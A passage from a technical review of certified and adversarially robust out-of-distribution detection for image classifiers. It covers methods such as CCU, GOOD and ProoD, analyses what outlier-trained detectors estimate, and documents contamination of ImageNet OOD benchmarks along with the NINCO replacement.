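| Dropout at test time | 81.0 | 23.9 |
| Training on generated borderline images | 73.0 | 25.3 |
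| Outlier Exposure | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| CCU | 100.0 | 100.0 |

An AUROC of zero means that the detector scored every attacked noise image as more familiar than every real test image. Several of these detectors had been nearly perfect on the same kind of noise before the attack. Training on generated borderline images protected completely against the attack only on SVHN.

The test favours CCU because it uses exactly the regions that CCU can certify. These regions are large ellipsoids. When Meinke and Hein trained ACET on cubes around uniform noise, the attack beat it on 64.5% of the noise images because the cubes barely overlap with the ellipsoids. CCU scored 100%, but its provable AUROC is 94.7% because it gives about 5% of real CIFAR-10 test images less than 11% confidence.

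CCU's test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, against 5.6% for the ordinary network and 4.7% for Outlier Exposure. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, CCU's AUROC was 94.2%, about one percentage point below Outlier Exposure's.

The method's main limitation is that Gaussian mixtures are crude models of photographs. It can certify that a network has low confidence on noise, but not on a picture of a chimpanzee when the network was trained to distinguish cats from dogs.

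### Intervals through the network

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, set out to certify exactly such pictures. Their method, guaranteed out-of-distribution detection (GOOD), relies on interval bound propagation, a technique for proving that a network resists adversarial examples. Instead of a number, each pixel value enters the network as an interval from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$. A linear layer with weights $W$ turns lower ends $\underline{x}$ and upper ends $\overline{x}$ into new upper ends

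$$\overline{z}=\max(W,0)\,\overline{x}+\min(W,0)\,\underline{x}+b$$

and into lower ends by the same formula with $\overline{x}$ and $\underline{x}$ exchanged. ReLU is then applied to both ends. Suppose one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second. Its output lies between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

The intervals are always valid but can be too wide, because they ignore how the units' values depend on each other. If two units copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method only guarantees that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This extra width adds up from layer to layer.

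At the last layer, the procedure yields an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on every difference $z_k - z_l$ between logits, with $u_{kk}=0$. The confidence anywhere in the cube is then at most

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

If the logits of ten classes differ by at most 0.5, no class can get a probability above 15.5%. Early in training, however, the upper bounds on these differences are so large that they would dominate the classification loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore minimise $\log(1+u^2/2)$, where $u$ is the largest bound, and slowly increase both the radius and the weight of this term.

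CIFAR-10 posed a further difficulty because the tiny-images collection still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after the team had removed the CIFAR images. Training for guaranteed low confidence on the whole collection made the network unsure about real test images too. GOOD80 training therefore seeks the guarantee only for the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest confidence bounds, and ordinary low confidence for the rest. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the trained network guarantees that no change of up to 0.01 per colour value can raise its confidence in any class above 22.7%.

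### Adversarial and guaranteed AUROC

Bitterwolf and colleagues used a worst-case AUROC to turn such bounds into a score. It is the probability that a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random outlier after the attacker has raised the outlier's confidence as much as the limit allows. Familiar images stay unchanged because the danger here is an outlier that passes as familiar.

Nobody can compute the worst change exactly, so there are two estimates of the worst-case AUROC. The adversarial AUROC uses the highest confidence that an attack finds. It is an upper bound, because a better attack might find a higher confidence. The guaranteed AUROC is a lower bound, because it uses the upper bound on confidence from the intervals. Suppose the network has 80% confidence on a familiar image and 30% on an outlier, an attack raises the outlier's confidence to 60%, and the intervals give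 an upper bound of 85%. This pair counts as a success for the ordinary and the adversarial AUROC but as a failure for the guaranteed one.

The gap matters because these detectors are unusually hard to attack. Training flattens the network's output around outliers, often so much that every gradient is zero. On MNIST, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to start from images with raised contrast to find a nonzero gradient. They also tested each network on the worst images found for all the others. Without this test, CEDA looked much more robust than it was.

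GOOD nearly solved the problem on SVHN. With a radius of 0.03 and CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers, its AUROC was 99.7%, its adversarial AUROC 98.4% and its guaranteed AUROC 98.1%, at 96.3% accuracy. On MNIST, GOOD's average confidence on handwritten letters, which were not in its training data, was 27.1%, compared with 75.0% for ACET and 87.9% for Outlier Exposure. But at the radius of 0.3 used for MNIST, its guaranteed AUROC for letters was only 3.3%.

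Certifying outliers also lowers accuracy far less than certifying the classification of familiar images. CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with the same interval technique had reached 71.2% accuracy at a radius of 2/255, while GOOD80 reaches 90.1% at a slightly larger radius. But ordinary networks reach 95%, and GOOD can't use their deeper architectures because the intervals become too wide. Attempts to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 gave less than 25% accuracy.

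### A certified gatekeeper beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, split the work between two networks. In their method, ProoD, a small discriminator with five layers estimates the probability $s(x)$ that an image is familiar. Any classifier can supply the class probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=s(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\frac{1}{K}\bigl(1-s(x)\bigr)$$

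This has the same form as CCU, but uses a certified network instead of the Gaussian mixtures. If interval bounds show that $s$ stays below $\bar{s}$ throughout a cube, the confidence there stays below $\frac{K-1}{K}\bar{s}+\frac{1}{K}$, whatever the classifier outputs. With ten classes and $\bar{s}=0.3$, this bound is 37%.

The discriminator has a single output, so training needs one bound per outlier instead of one for every pair of classes, and is much more stable than training with GOOD. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier as in Outlier Exposure, applying the loss to the combined prediction. The discriminator never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy depends on the classifier alone. The classifier is already unsure on unaltered outliers, and if an attack makes it certain, the discriminator limits the confidence of the combined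 prediction.

The discriminator learns from equal numbers of familiar images and worst-case outliers, so in normal use it underestimates the probability that an image is familiar. Adding a constant $\Delta$ to its logit corrects for this by multiplying the odds that an image is familiar by $e^{\Delta}$. For CIFAR-10, the team chose $\Delta=3$, a factor of about 20, which gives up much of the guarantee in exchange for good performance on unaltered images. For an outlier with $\bar{s}=0.1$, the shift raises $\bar{s}$ to 0.69 and the confidence bound from 19% to 72%.

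ProoD also solves the problem of certainty far from the data that the ReLU theorem describes. The discriminator's logit is

$$g(x)=b-\sum_j e^{h_j}a_j(x)$$

where the $a_j$ are the outputs of its last ReLU layer. The weights $-e^{h_j}$ are negative by construction. Along a ray away from the origin, each $a_j$ eventually becomes a straight line. It can never be negative, so its slope is zero or positive. If at least one slope is positive, $g$ falls without limit, $s$ goes to zero and every class gets probability $1/K$. The growth that makes ordinary ReLU networks certain here makes the discriminator reject the input. The exception is a direction in which all the $a_j$ stop growing. Meinke and colleagues searched for one from 100 starting points by gradient methods and found none.

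### The five methods compared

The table shows results in per cent for all five methods on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as outliers and a radius of 0.01. All five used the tiny-images collection for training. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the simple convolutional networks, and Meinke and colleagues tested the ResNet-18 networks.

| Method | Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
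|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | convolutional | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | convolutional | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| CEDA | convolutional | 88.6 | 91.8 | 31.9 | 0 |
| ACET | convolutional | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| CCU | convolutional | 91.6 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0 |
| GOOD80 | convolutional | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, all outliers | convolutional | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |
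| Outlier Exposure | ResNet-18 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| ProoD | ResNet-18 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 43.9 | 41.9 |

ProoD matches Outlier Exposure on unaltered images and has about the same guarantee as GOOD80. CCU's guarantee is useless here because an ellipsoid that encloses the whole cube is so large that, even for noise, its bound on confidence exceeds the highest confidence on any real test image.

ACET has by far the best adversarial AUROC, but such figures have proved unreliable. An outside group had published nearly perfect adversarial AUROCs at a radius of 8/255 for ACET and for ATOM, a related method that selects hard outliers. Meinke and colleagues attacked the same networks at a smaller radius of 0.01. On CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers, both methods fell to 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, ATOM scored 14.4% and ACET 80.5%. When the team retrained ACET with a different outlier collection, its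 adversarial AUROC on CIFAR-10 was only 4.0%.

The measured adversarial AUROC can depend heavily on the attack. For the pre-trained GOOD80 network, the team measured 63.9% in the later paper and 48.2% in the earlier one, probably because the later attack worked less well against it. The guaranteed figures were nearly the same, at 42.5% and 42.3%. For ProoD, the adversarial and guaranteed figures in the table are only two points apart, so no attack could lower its adversarial AUROC there by more than that.

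A guaranteed AUROC of 42% is weak, since random guessing would get 50% with or without an attack. ProoD's achievement is to stay near that level under attack while scoring 96% without one. Its guarantees were better on a set of nine animal types from ImageNet, ranging from 52.7% with smooth noise as outliers to 67.4% with aircraft. They were worse on CIFAR-100, at 23.1% with CIFAR-10 as outliers.

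The guarantee disappears at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images. On CIFAR-10, ProoD accepts 9.1% of unaltered SVHN images as familiar, and all of them under attack. Meinke and colleagues state that no current method can give useful bounds on this error rate. The certificate is therefore of little use to an operator who has to pick a threshold, unless the threshold is strict enough to reject many familiar images.

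All of these methods also need suitable outliers for training. The 2024 survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* praises GOOD for its formal guarantees but warns that robust detectors trained on outlier images depend heavily on the quality of those images.

 *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) adds that including outliers in adversarial training may further weaken a network's performance on familiar images.

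### Low confidence as a defence against adversarial examples

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, applied the same idea to adversarial examples made from familiar images. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give such an image its correct class with high confidence. Their version teaches it to become less sure as the change $\delta$ grows. The target is a mixture of the correct class, with weight $(1-\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\epsilon)^{10}$, and equal probabilities for all classes. Halfway to the limit, that weight is 0.1%. In use, the network rejects images below a confidence threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images. Stutz and colleagues trained only on l-infinity attacks and measured the error under attack among images that pass the threshold. On SVHN, the error under the attacks used in training was 39.1%,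 against 56.0% for adversarial training with the same share of clean images. Under l2 attacks, which were not used to train either network, it was 29.0% against 99.4%. The results on CIFAR-10 were less encouraging. The new method did worse on the l-infinity attack used in training (68.4% against 62.7%) and failed almost completely at twice the radius (92.4%), though it did far better under l2 attacks (52.2% against 98.4%) and made fewer errors on clean images.

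### Certified and robust detection in 2025 and 2026

Recent work also covers other threat models. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that current detectors are still not robust to adversarial samples. It proposes a form of adversarial training that would remove one of ProoD's main requirements, a large collection of outliers, but the defence is empirical and provides no certificate. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) builds on smoothing, a family of techniques that combine a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an image.

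*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector that is guaranteed to refuse every adversarial example within a given l2 limit, though it also refuses some clean images. The guarantee relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a network's output can change. When an attacker pushes an image across a decision boundary, the wrong class's lead can't exceed this constant times the size of the change. The detector therefore catches every such image within the limit by refusing any image whose lead is no larger than the constant times the limit. This protects against altered images of the classes the network was trained on, whereas GOOD and ProoD deal with images from outside those classes.

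Another certificate concerns detectors that keep learning while in use and can therefore train on their own mistakes. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents WARDEN, a detector with guarantees on its false alarms and on which examples it admits to its memory. In a stress test, the attacker moved every outlier part of the way towards the nearest familiar example in feature space. The guarantees held at every attack strength. Wrongly admitted examples never made up more than 0.8% of the memory, compared with over 91% without the admission check, and false alarms averaged between 4.5% and 5.8%. But the guarantees don't cover the share of outliers that WARDEN detects, which fell from 61.5% without the attack to 21.6% when the attacker moved them a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% at three quarters.

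## What detectors trained on outliers estimate

Hein's group was one of many to train detectors on outlier images. The methods use different losses and compute different scores from the network's output, and most papers focus on beating earlier results. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues worked out what several of these methods would compute after perfect training. They found that each method estimates the probability that an image is in-distribution, the classifier's confidence assuming that it is, or both.

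### The density ratio

Suppose that a share $\pi$ of all inputs is in-distribution, with density $p_{\text{in}}$, and that the rest come from a known out-distribution with density $p_{\text{out}}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input $x$ is in-distribution is

$$s(x)=\frac{\pi\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{\pi\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{r(x)+\lambda},\qquad r(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)},\quad \lambda=\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

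Since $\lambda$ is the same for every input, $s$ rises whenever the density ratio $r$ rises, so both rank inputs in the same order. AUROC depends only on which of two inputs scores higher, so it doesn't change under a strictly increasing transformation of the score. Such a transformation also preserves the false positive rate at a fixed share of accepted in-distribution inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove the converse, that two scores with the same AUROC for every pair of distributions are strictly increasing functions of each other.

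Among detectors that wrongly flag the same share of in-distribution inputs, one that thresholds this ratio catches the most outliers. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives this from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number $x$. In-distribution inputs are normally distributed with mean 0, and outliers are normally distributed with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio of the in-distribution density to the outlier density is then $e^{2-2x}$.

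| Input | In-distribution density | Outlier density | Ratio | $s$ if half the inputs are outliers | $s$ if a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 403 | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 7.4 | 88.1% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 0.14 | 11.9% | 54.9% |

Changing the share of outliers changes every probability but not the order of the inputs. The in-distribution density alone gives a different order because it has the same value at −2 and 2. Its AUROC is 85.5%, compared with 92.1% for the ratio.

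### Discriminators and density models

The simplest way to estimate $s$ is to train a binary discriminator, a network that only distinguishes in-distribution images from outliers. If it outputs the probability $q$ for an input, its expected cross-entropy loss there is $-s\log q-(1-s)\log(1-q)$. This loss is smallest at $q=s$, where its derivative is zero, so a perfectly trained discriminator outputs $s$.

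A density model, which learns only $p_{\text{in}}$, is the special case where the outliers are uniform noise. Uniform noise has the same density everywhere, so the ratio is proportional to $p_{\text{in}}$, and a perfect density model orders images just as a perfect discriminator between training images and noise would. This helps explain why density models often detect outliers poorly, since a network learns little about unfamiliar photographs by learning to reject noise.

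In tests on CIFAR-10, such a discriminator and PixelCNN++, a density model, both had an AUROC of 100% on uniform noise. On seven other outlier sets, the discriminator averaged 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing, and PixelCNN++ averaged 57.1%. They differed widely on SVHN, where the discriminator scored 71.2% and PixelCNN++ only 7.1%. The equivalence holds for perfect training, but real training has almost no effect on how either model scores images that are nothing like its training data or the noise.

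*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same mathematics to reach a more hopeful conclusion about density. Density is the best possible score if the outliers are spread uniformly, so it could work well in a space of learned features where outliers are spread that way.

### Adding the classifier's confidence

Classifiers trained on outliers can also use the class labels. Let $p(k\mid x,\text{in})$ be the probability of class $k$ if the image $x$ is in-distribution, and let $c(x)$ be the largest of these probabilities.

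One method adds a background class for outliers to the $K$ ordinary classes. After perfect training, the background class has probability $1-s$, and each ordinary class $k$ has probability $s\,p(k\mid x,\text{in})$. A detector can score an input by one minus the background probability, which is $s$, or by the highest probability of any ordinary class, which is $s\,c$.

Outlier Exposure keeps the $K$ classes and trains for equal probabilities on outliers. At a given $x$, the network sees the true class distribution with weight $s$ and equal probabilities with weight $1-s$. Cross-entropy is lowest when the prediction matches the average target, so the optimum is

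$$p(k\mid x)=s(x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-s(x)}{K}$$

ProoD, the certified detector, has this formula built into its architecture. The confidence of a network trained with Outlier Exposure is therefore $s\,(c-\frac1K)+\frac1K$.

Energy-based detection scores an image by its energy, the negative logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Training lowers the energy on familiar images and raises it on outliers. Adding a constant to all logits changes the energy but not the class probabilities, so the network can encode $s$ in the energy without harming its classification. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, this method also orders images by $s$ alone.

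The scores can disagree. Suppose there are ten classes and two images, one almost certainly familiar but hard to classify, the other probably an outlier that resembles one class:

| Score | Methods | Image with $s=95\%$, $c=20\%$ | Image with $s=25\%$, $c=70\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | Discriminator, background class, energy | 95.0% | 25.0% |
| $s\,c$ | Highest ordinary class, with a background class | 19.0% | 17.5% |
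| $s\,(c-\frac1K)+\frac1K$ | Outlier Exposure | 19.5% | 25.0% |

Only Outlier Exposure scores the second image as more familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a classifier identifies the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier gives every country a probability of $1/K$ when it sees a photograph of that side. A network trained with Outlier Exposure, with pictures of poker chips as the outliers, also gives every country $1/K$ for the chips. Its confidence therefore can't distinguish the chips from half of the coin photographs, but the scores $s$ and $s\,c$ can.

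### The comparison under equal training

To compare the methods fairly, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained them using the same WideResNet architecture, schedule and image augmentation. The outliers came from OpenImages, a collection of nearly nine million photographs. In one network, an ordinary classifier and a discriminator shared features but had separate outputs.

The table shows false positive rates at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The averages cover seven outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, none of them used in training.

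| Method | Score | CIFAR-10 network, average | CIFAR-10 network, SVHN | CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 network, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | confidence | 53.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% | 67.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | confidence | 15.2% | 9.6% | 54.1% | 35.0% |
| Background class | $s$ | 18.8% | 2.4% | 72.0% | 31.1% |
| Background class | $s\,c$ | 16.5% | 7.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% |
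| Shared features | $s$ | 19.6% | 4.7% | 77.5% | 31.9% |
| Shared features | $s\,c$ | 16.0% | 8.6% | 58.8% | 33.0% |

Training on outliers matters far more than which of these methods is used. Across five settings, including one with animal classes from ImageNet, the methods in the last five rows average between 18.4% and 19.6%, against 60.8% for ordinary classifiers. Using $s$ alone works better on house numbers, while including the classifier's confidence works better on photographs of objects like those in CIFAR-10, so which score has the lower average depends on the mix of test sets.

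Training details can matter much more. When Bitterwolf and colleagues reduced the weight of the outlier term in Outlier Exposure from 1 to 0.1, the average for CIFAR-100 rose from 35.0% to 52.4%. They also warn that if the outliers are resized with a different interpolation method from the familiar images, the network learns to recognise the resizing, reaches perfect training accuracy and detects no new kinds of outlier. A paper that compares its own carefully tuned method with published results for an older one may therefore report an advantage that does not come from the new loss. Errors in the test images, which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) documented in *In or Out?*, can also produce such an advantage.

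### What the shared features contribute

Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained the classifier and the discriminator as separate networks and combined their outputs with the Outlier Exposure formula. The separate networks had an average false positive rate of 21.4% for CIFAR-10 and 41.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 16.1% and 33.1% for the network with shared features.

Most of this gain comes from a better discriminator. Pairing the separately trained classifier with the discriminator from the shared network gave 16.0% and 33.4%, almost the same as the shared network's results. Learning to tell cats from trucks apparently gives the discriminator features that also help it recognise unfamiliar objects.

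The classifier sometimes benefits as well. On CIFAR-10, detecting outliers by the confidence of the shared network's classifier gave an average false positive rate of 29.3%, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary classifier, although no part of the loss penalized the classifier's confidence on outliers. On CIFAR-100, the rate barely improved (67.2% against 67.6%). Classification accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

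A discriminator can also learn from unlabelled familiar images, which standard Outlier Exposure can't use. With labels for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, Outlier Exposure had an accuracy of 72.5% and an average false positive rate of 86.4%. The shared network, which also used the unlabelled images, had an accuracy of 86.7% and an average false positive rate of 29.7% with the score $s\,c$.

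### Which outliers to train on

The optimal score depends on $p_{\text{out}}$, but nobody knows which outliers a deployed classifier will receive. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images as the source of outliers, the false positive rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.0% to 24.8% for the background-class score $s$ and from 54.1% to 26.1% for Outlier Exposure. The CIFAR images were selected from Tiny Images, so these outliers differ from them mainly in content. The two experiments also used different augmentation, which may explain part of the change. The creators of Tiny Images have withdrawn it because it contains offensive pictures, and in 2022 Bitterwolf and colleagues knew of no established replacement that worked as well.

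Unsuitable training outliers can make $s$ nearly useless for detecting other outliers. With SVHN as the only training outliers, the discriminator in the shared CIFAR-10 network separated house numbers perfectly, but its AUROC on seven other outlier sets averaged 58.5%. Multiplying $s$ by the classifier's confidence $c$ raised the average to 90.2%. The classifier's confidence doesn't depend directly on the choice of outliers, so it still helps when that choice is poor. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend $s\,c$ as the safest score for an unknown situation, though they leave open whether it is fundamentally worse than the Outlier Exposure score in some cases.

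Later work supports the emphasis on the outliers. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) reports that Outlier Exposure helped greatly on small datasets, where the training outliers closely resembled the test outliers, and that the resemblance was weaker on large datasets. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) proves an upper bound on the expected error for unseen outliers. The bound increases as their distribution gets further from that of the training outliers. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) takes its training and test outliers from different groups of datasets to keep such resemblance from inflating benchmark scores.

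### Uses and objections

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, used the joint training of classifier and discriminator as a baseline for a broader task. Their system should refuse outliers and also familiar images that it would misclassify. They prove that the best rule is to refuse an image when

$$a\,(1-c)+\frac{b}{r}>t$$

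where $a$, $b$ and $t$ depend on the costs of the different errors. This rule adds the two kinds of doubt, whereas $s\,c$ multiplies two probabilities. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the condition $s\,c<\tau$ can be rewritten as $(1-c)+\tau\lambda/r>1-\tau$. So thresholding $s\,c$ is optimal if accepting an outlier costs exactly as much as misclassifying a familiar image, and if $\lambda$ matches the real mix of inputs. With other costs, the weights need adjusting.

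In their tests, accepting an outlier counted three times as much as a misclassification. When training and test outliers came from the same sets, their rule had a lower average error than the 2022 baseline on all seven sets (0.213 against 0.231 overall). Part of the gain may come from a correction for familiar images mixed in with the training outliers. When training and test outliers came from different sets, a version of their rule that used no outliers beat the outlier-trained version in seven of ten comparisons. So a poor estimate of the density ratio can be worse than a simpler score that needs no outliers.

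Li and colleagues reject most of the field's methods, including those trained on outliers. They go too far in arguing that Outlier Exposure can't solve the problem because the network still has only the familiar classes to choose from. The 2022 analysis shows that with suitable outliers, the network's confidence contains $s$. The information disappears only for images that the classifier can't assign to any class, such as the common side of the coin.

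Their experiments on the choice of outliers are more damaging. They trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the background class. It recognised bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers. They conclude that a background class is the most natural remedy, but that it requires examples representative of the inputs the classifier will be given, and that getting these is often unrealistic.

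They also found that Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered but still recognisable images of its own classes. Accuracy on ordinary test images also fell significantly. Bitterwolf and colleagues had measured a loss of only 0.1 percentage points on such images, so the size of the drop probably depends on the training setup and the outliers. A detector that rejects every blurred or foggy picture of a cat would do well in some benchmarks but be impractical to use.

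*AOE* (2026) disputes Outlier Exposure's target of equal probabilities and instead trains the network on a softened version of its own predictions for each outlier, so the formula for the Outlier Exposure optimum does not apply. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) fits one set of feature directions to familiar images and another to outliers, then scores an image by comparing how well each set reconstructs the image's features.

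## Errors in ImageNet tests of out-of-distribution detection

The standard large-scale test of a detector measures the usual false positive rate, with ImageNet-1K, the version with 1,000 classes, as the familiar data and images from another collection as the outliers. The test makes sense only if none of the outlier images shows anything from those classes, even in the background. In 2023 Bitterwolf and colleagues found that most of the collections in use were badly contaminated with images from those classes.

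### Known objects in the foreign images

They inspected 400 random images from each collection and left out unclear cases, which made up at most 6.7%. Some collections contained whole classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Places, for instance, includes hayfields, and hay is an ImageNet class. Other images had labels outside ImageNet's classes but also showed an object from one of them, such as a plane in a picture labelled "sky" or a zebra in one labelled "striped".

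Five of the collections come from ImageNet-21K, the larger set of about 21,800 classes that includes the 1,000. Removing the 1,000 by name still leaves images of the same objects, because many of the remaining classes overlap with them. For example, "police dog" is a separate class but mostly shows German shepherds, which are one of the 1,000.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) later measured how much these errors matter. For EVA02-L, a strong classifier, they recorded the lowest false positive rate among 21 detectors, first on each full collection and then on only the images that had passed the 2023 audit.

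| Collection | Contents | Images with known objects | Lowest false positive rate, full | Lowest false positive rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
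| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K classes | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSetClasses | Classes from ImageNet's 2010 contest | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 47 patterns | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | Photographs that people had checked | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

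A filtered version of Textures, without four patterns that coincide with ImageNet classes, still had known objects in 20.0% of its images.

### How contamination changes a ranking

Suppose a share $p$ of the supposedly foreign images contains a known object. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of those images and a share $f$ of the truly foreign ones, its measured false positive rate is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,f$$

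Only $f$ measures real errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test images contain a known object, so $p$ is 20%. A perfect detector accepts those 200 and rejects the rest. Its true error rate is zero, but the test gives 20%. A worse detector accepts 80 of the 800 foreign images and only 80 of the 200 images with known objects. Its true error rate is 10%, but the test gives 16%, so it ranks above the perfect detector.

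In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a vision transformer (ViT) confidently classified a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background as "orange". The weaker ResNet-50 wrongly classified it as "squirrel monkey", but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image. The test counted the ViT's result as an error and the ResNet-50's as a success. On Species, more than 85% of the errors counted against one strong detector were images that contained known objects.

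Cleaning the test sets therefore raises the scores of good detectors more than those of weak ones. With a ViT, removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the false positive rate by 25.6 points for plain confidence and by 33.2 points for the stronger Mahalanobis detector. In the tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, a different detector ranked first after cleaning on seven of the eleven collections. Some of those changes may be due to chance, because the cleaned samples have only 151 to 383 images each. The 2020 audit of adversarial defences also overturned rankings, but there the faulty tests had made weak defences look strong.

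### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues also built a replacement, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 classes from Species and the rest from collections of food, scenes and household objects, and from websites. They chose varied and difficult classes because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter.

A class counted as out-of-distribution only if it matched none of the names ImageNet gives its own classes. Sumatran orangutans did not count, because ImageNet has a class named both "orangutan" and "Pongo pygmaeus". "Pongo pygmaeus" covers only the Bornean species, but "orangutan" also covers the Sumatran one. Northern elephant seals would count, because ImageNet's sea lion class does not include them.

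Bitterwolf and colleagues then looked at every image themselves. They displayed the five classes that a ViT ranked most likely for each image, to help them remember the 1,000 classes. They removed an image if any part of a known object was visible, if they were unsure, or if the foreign object itself was missing, as in photographs of animal tracks. They also released the 2,715 images from the older collections that passed the audit.

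They recommend computing the false positive rate for each class and then averaging, so that every class counts equally, whether it has 31 images or 176. Many later users pool all the images instead. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.ninco*, pooling gives slightly different results.

### Rankings by architecture and pretraining

The 2023 comparison covered eleven detectors on 26 classifiers. These detectors work on an already trained classifier, so they need no training outliers, unlike the methods that use them to estimate a density ratio. Some detectors use only the logits, while others also use the features $\varphi(x)$ that enter the last layer.

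The Mahalanobis detector averages the features of each class's training images to get a mean $\mu_c$, and computes one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. An image's distance from class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

and the detector rejects the image if even the smallest of these distances is too large. The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images vary little. The relative version subtracts the distance to the mean of all training images. ViM measures how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which training features mostly vary, and adds the result as an extra logit. Relative cosine uses only the angles between the features and the class means.

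The table gives average false positive rates on NINCO in per cent.

| Classifier | Pretraining | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM | Relative cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.9 | 27.5 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 45.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21K | 47.2 | 49.6 | 42.4 | 41.5 | 42.6 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21K | 51.1 | 62.8 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 48.2 |
| ViT-B | none | 69.5 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
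| ConvNeXt-B | none | 64.7 | 65.8 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 58.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 300 million Google images | 63.2 | 87.4 | 68.7 | 89.2 | 63.7 |

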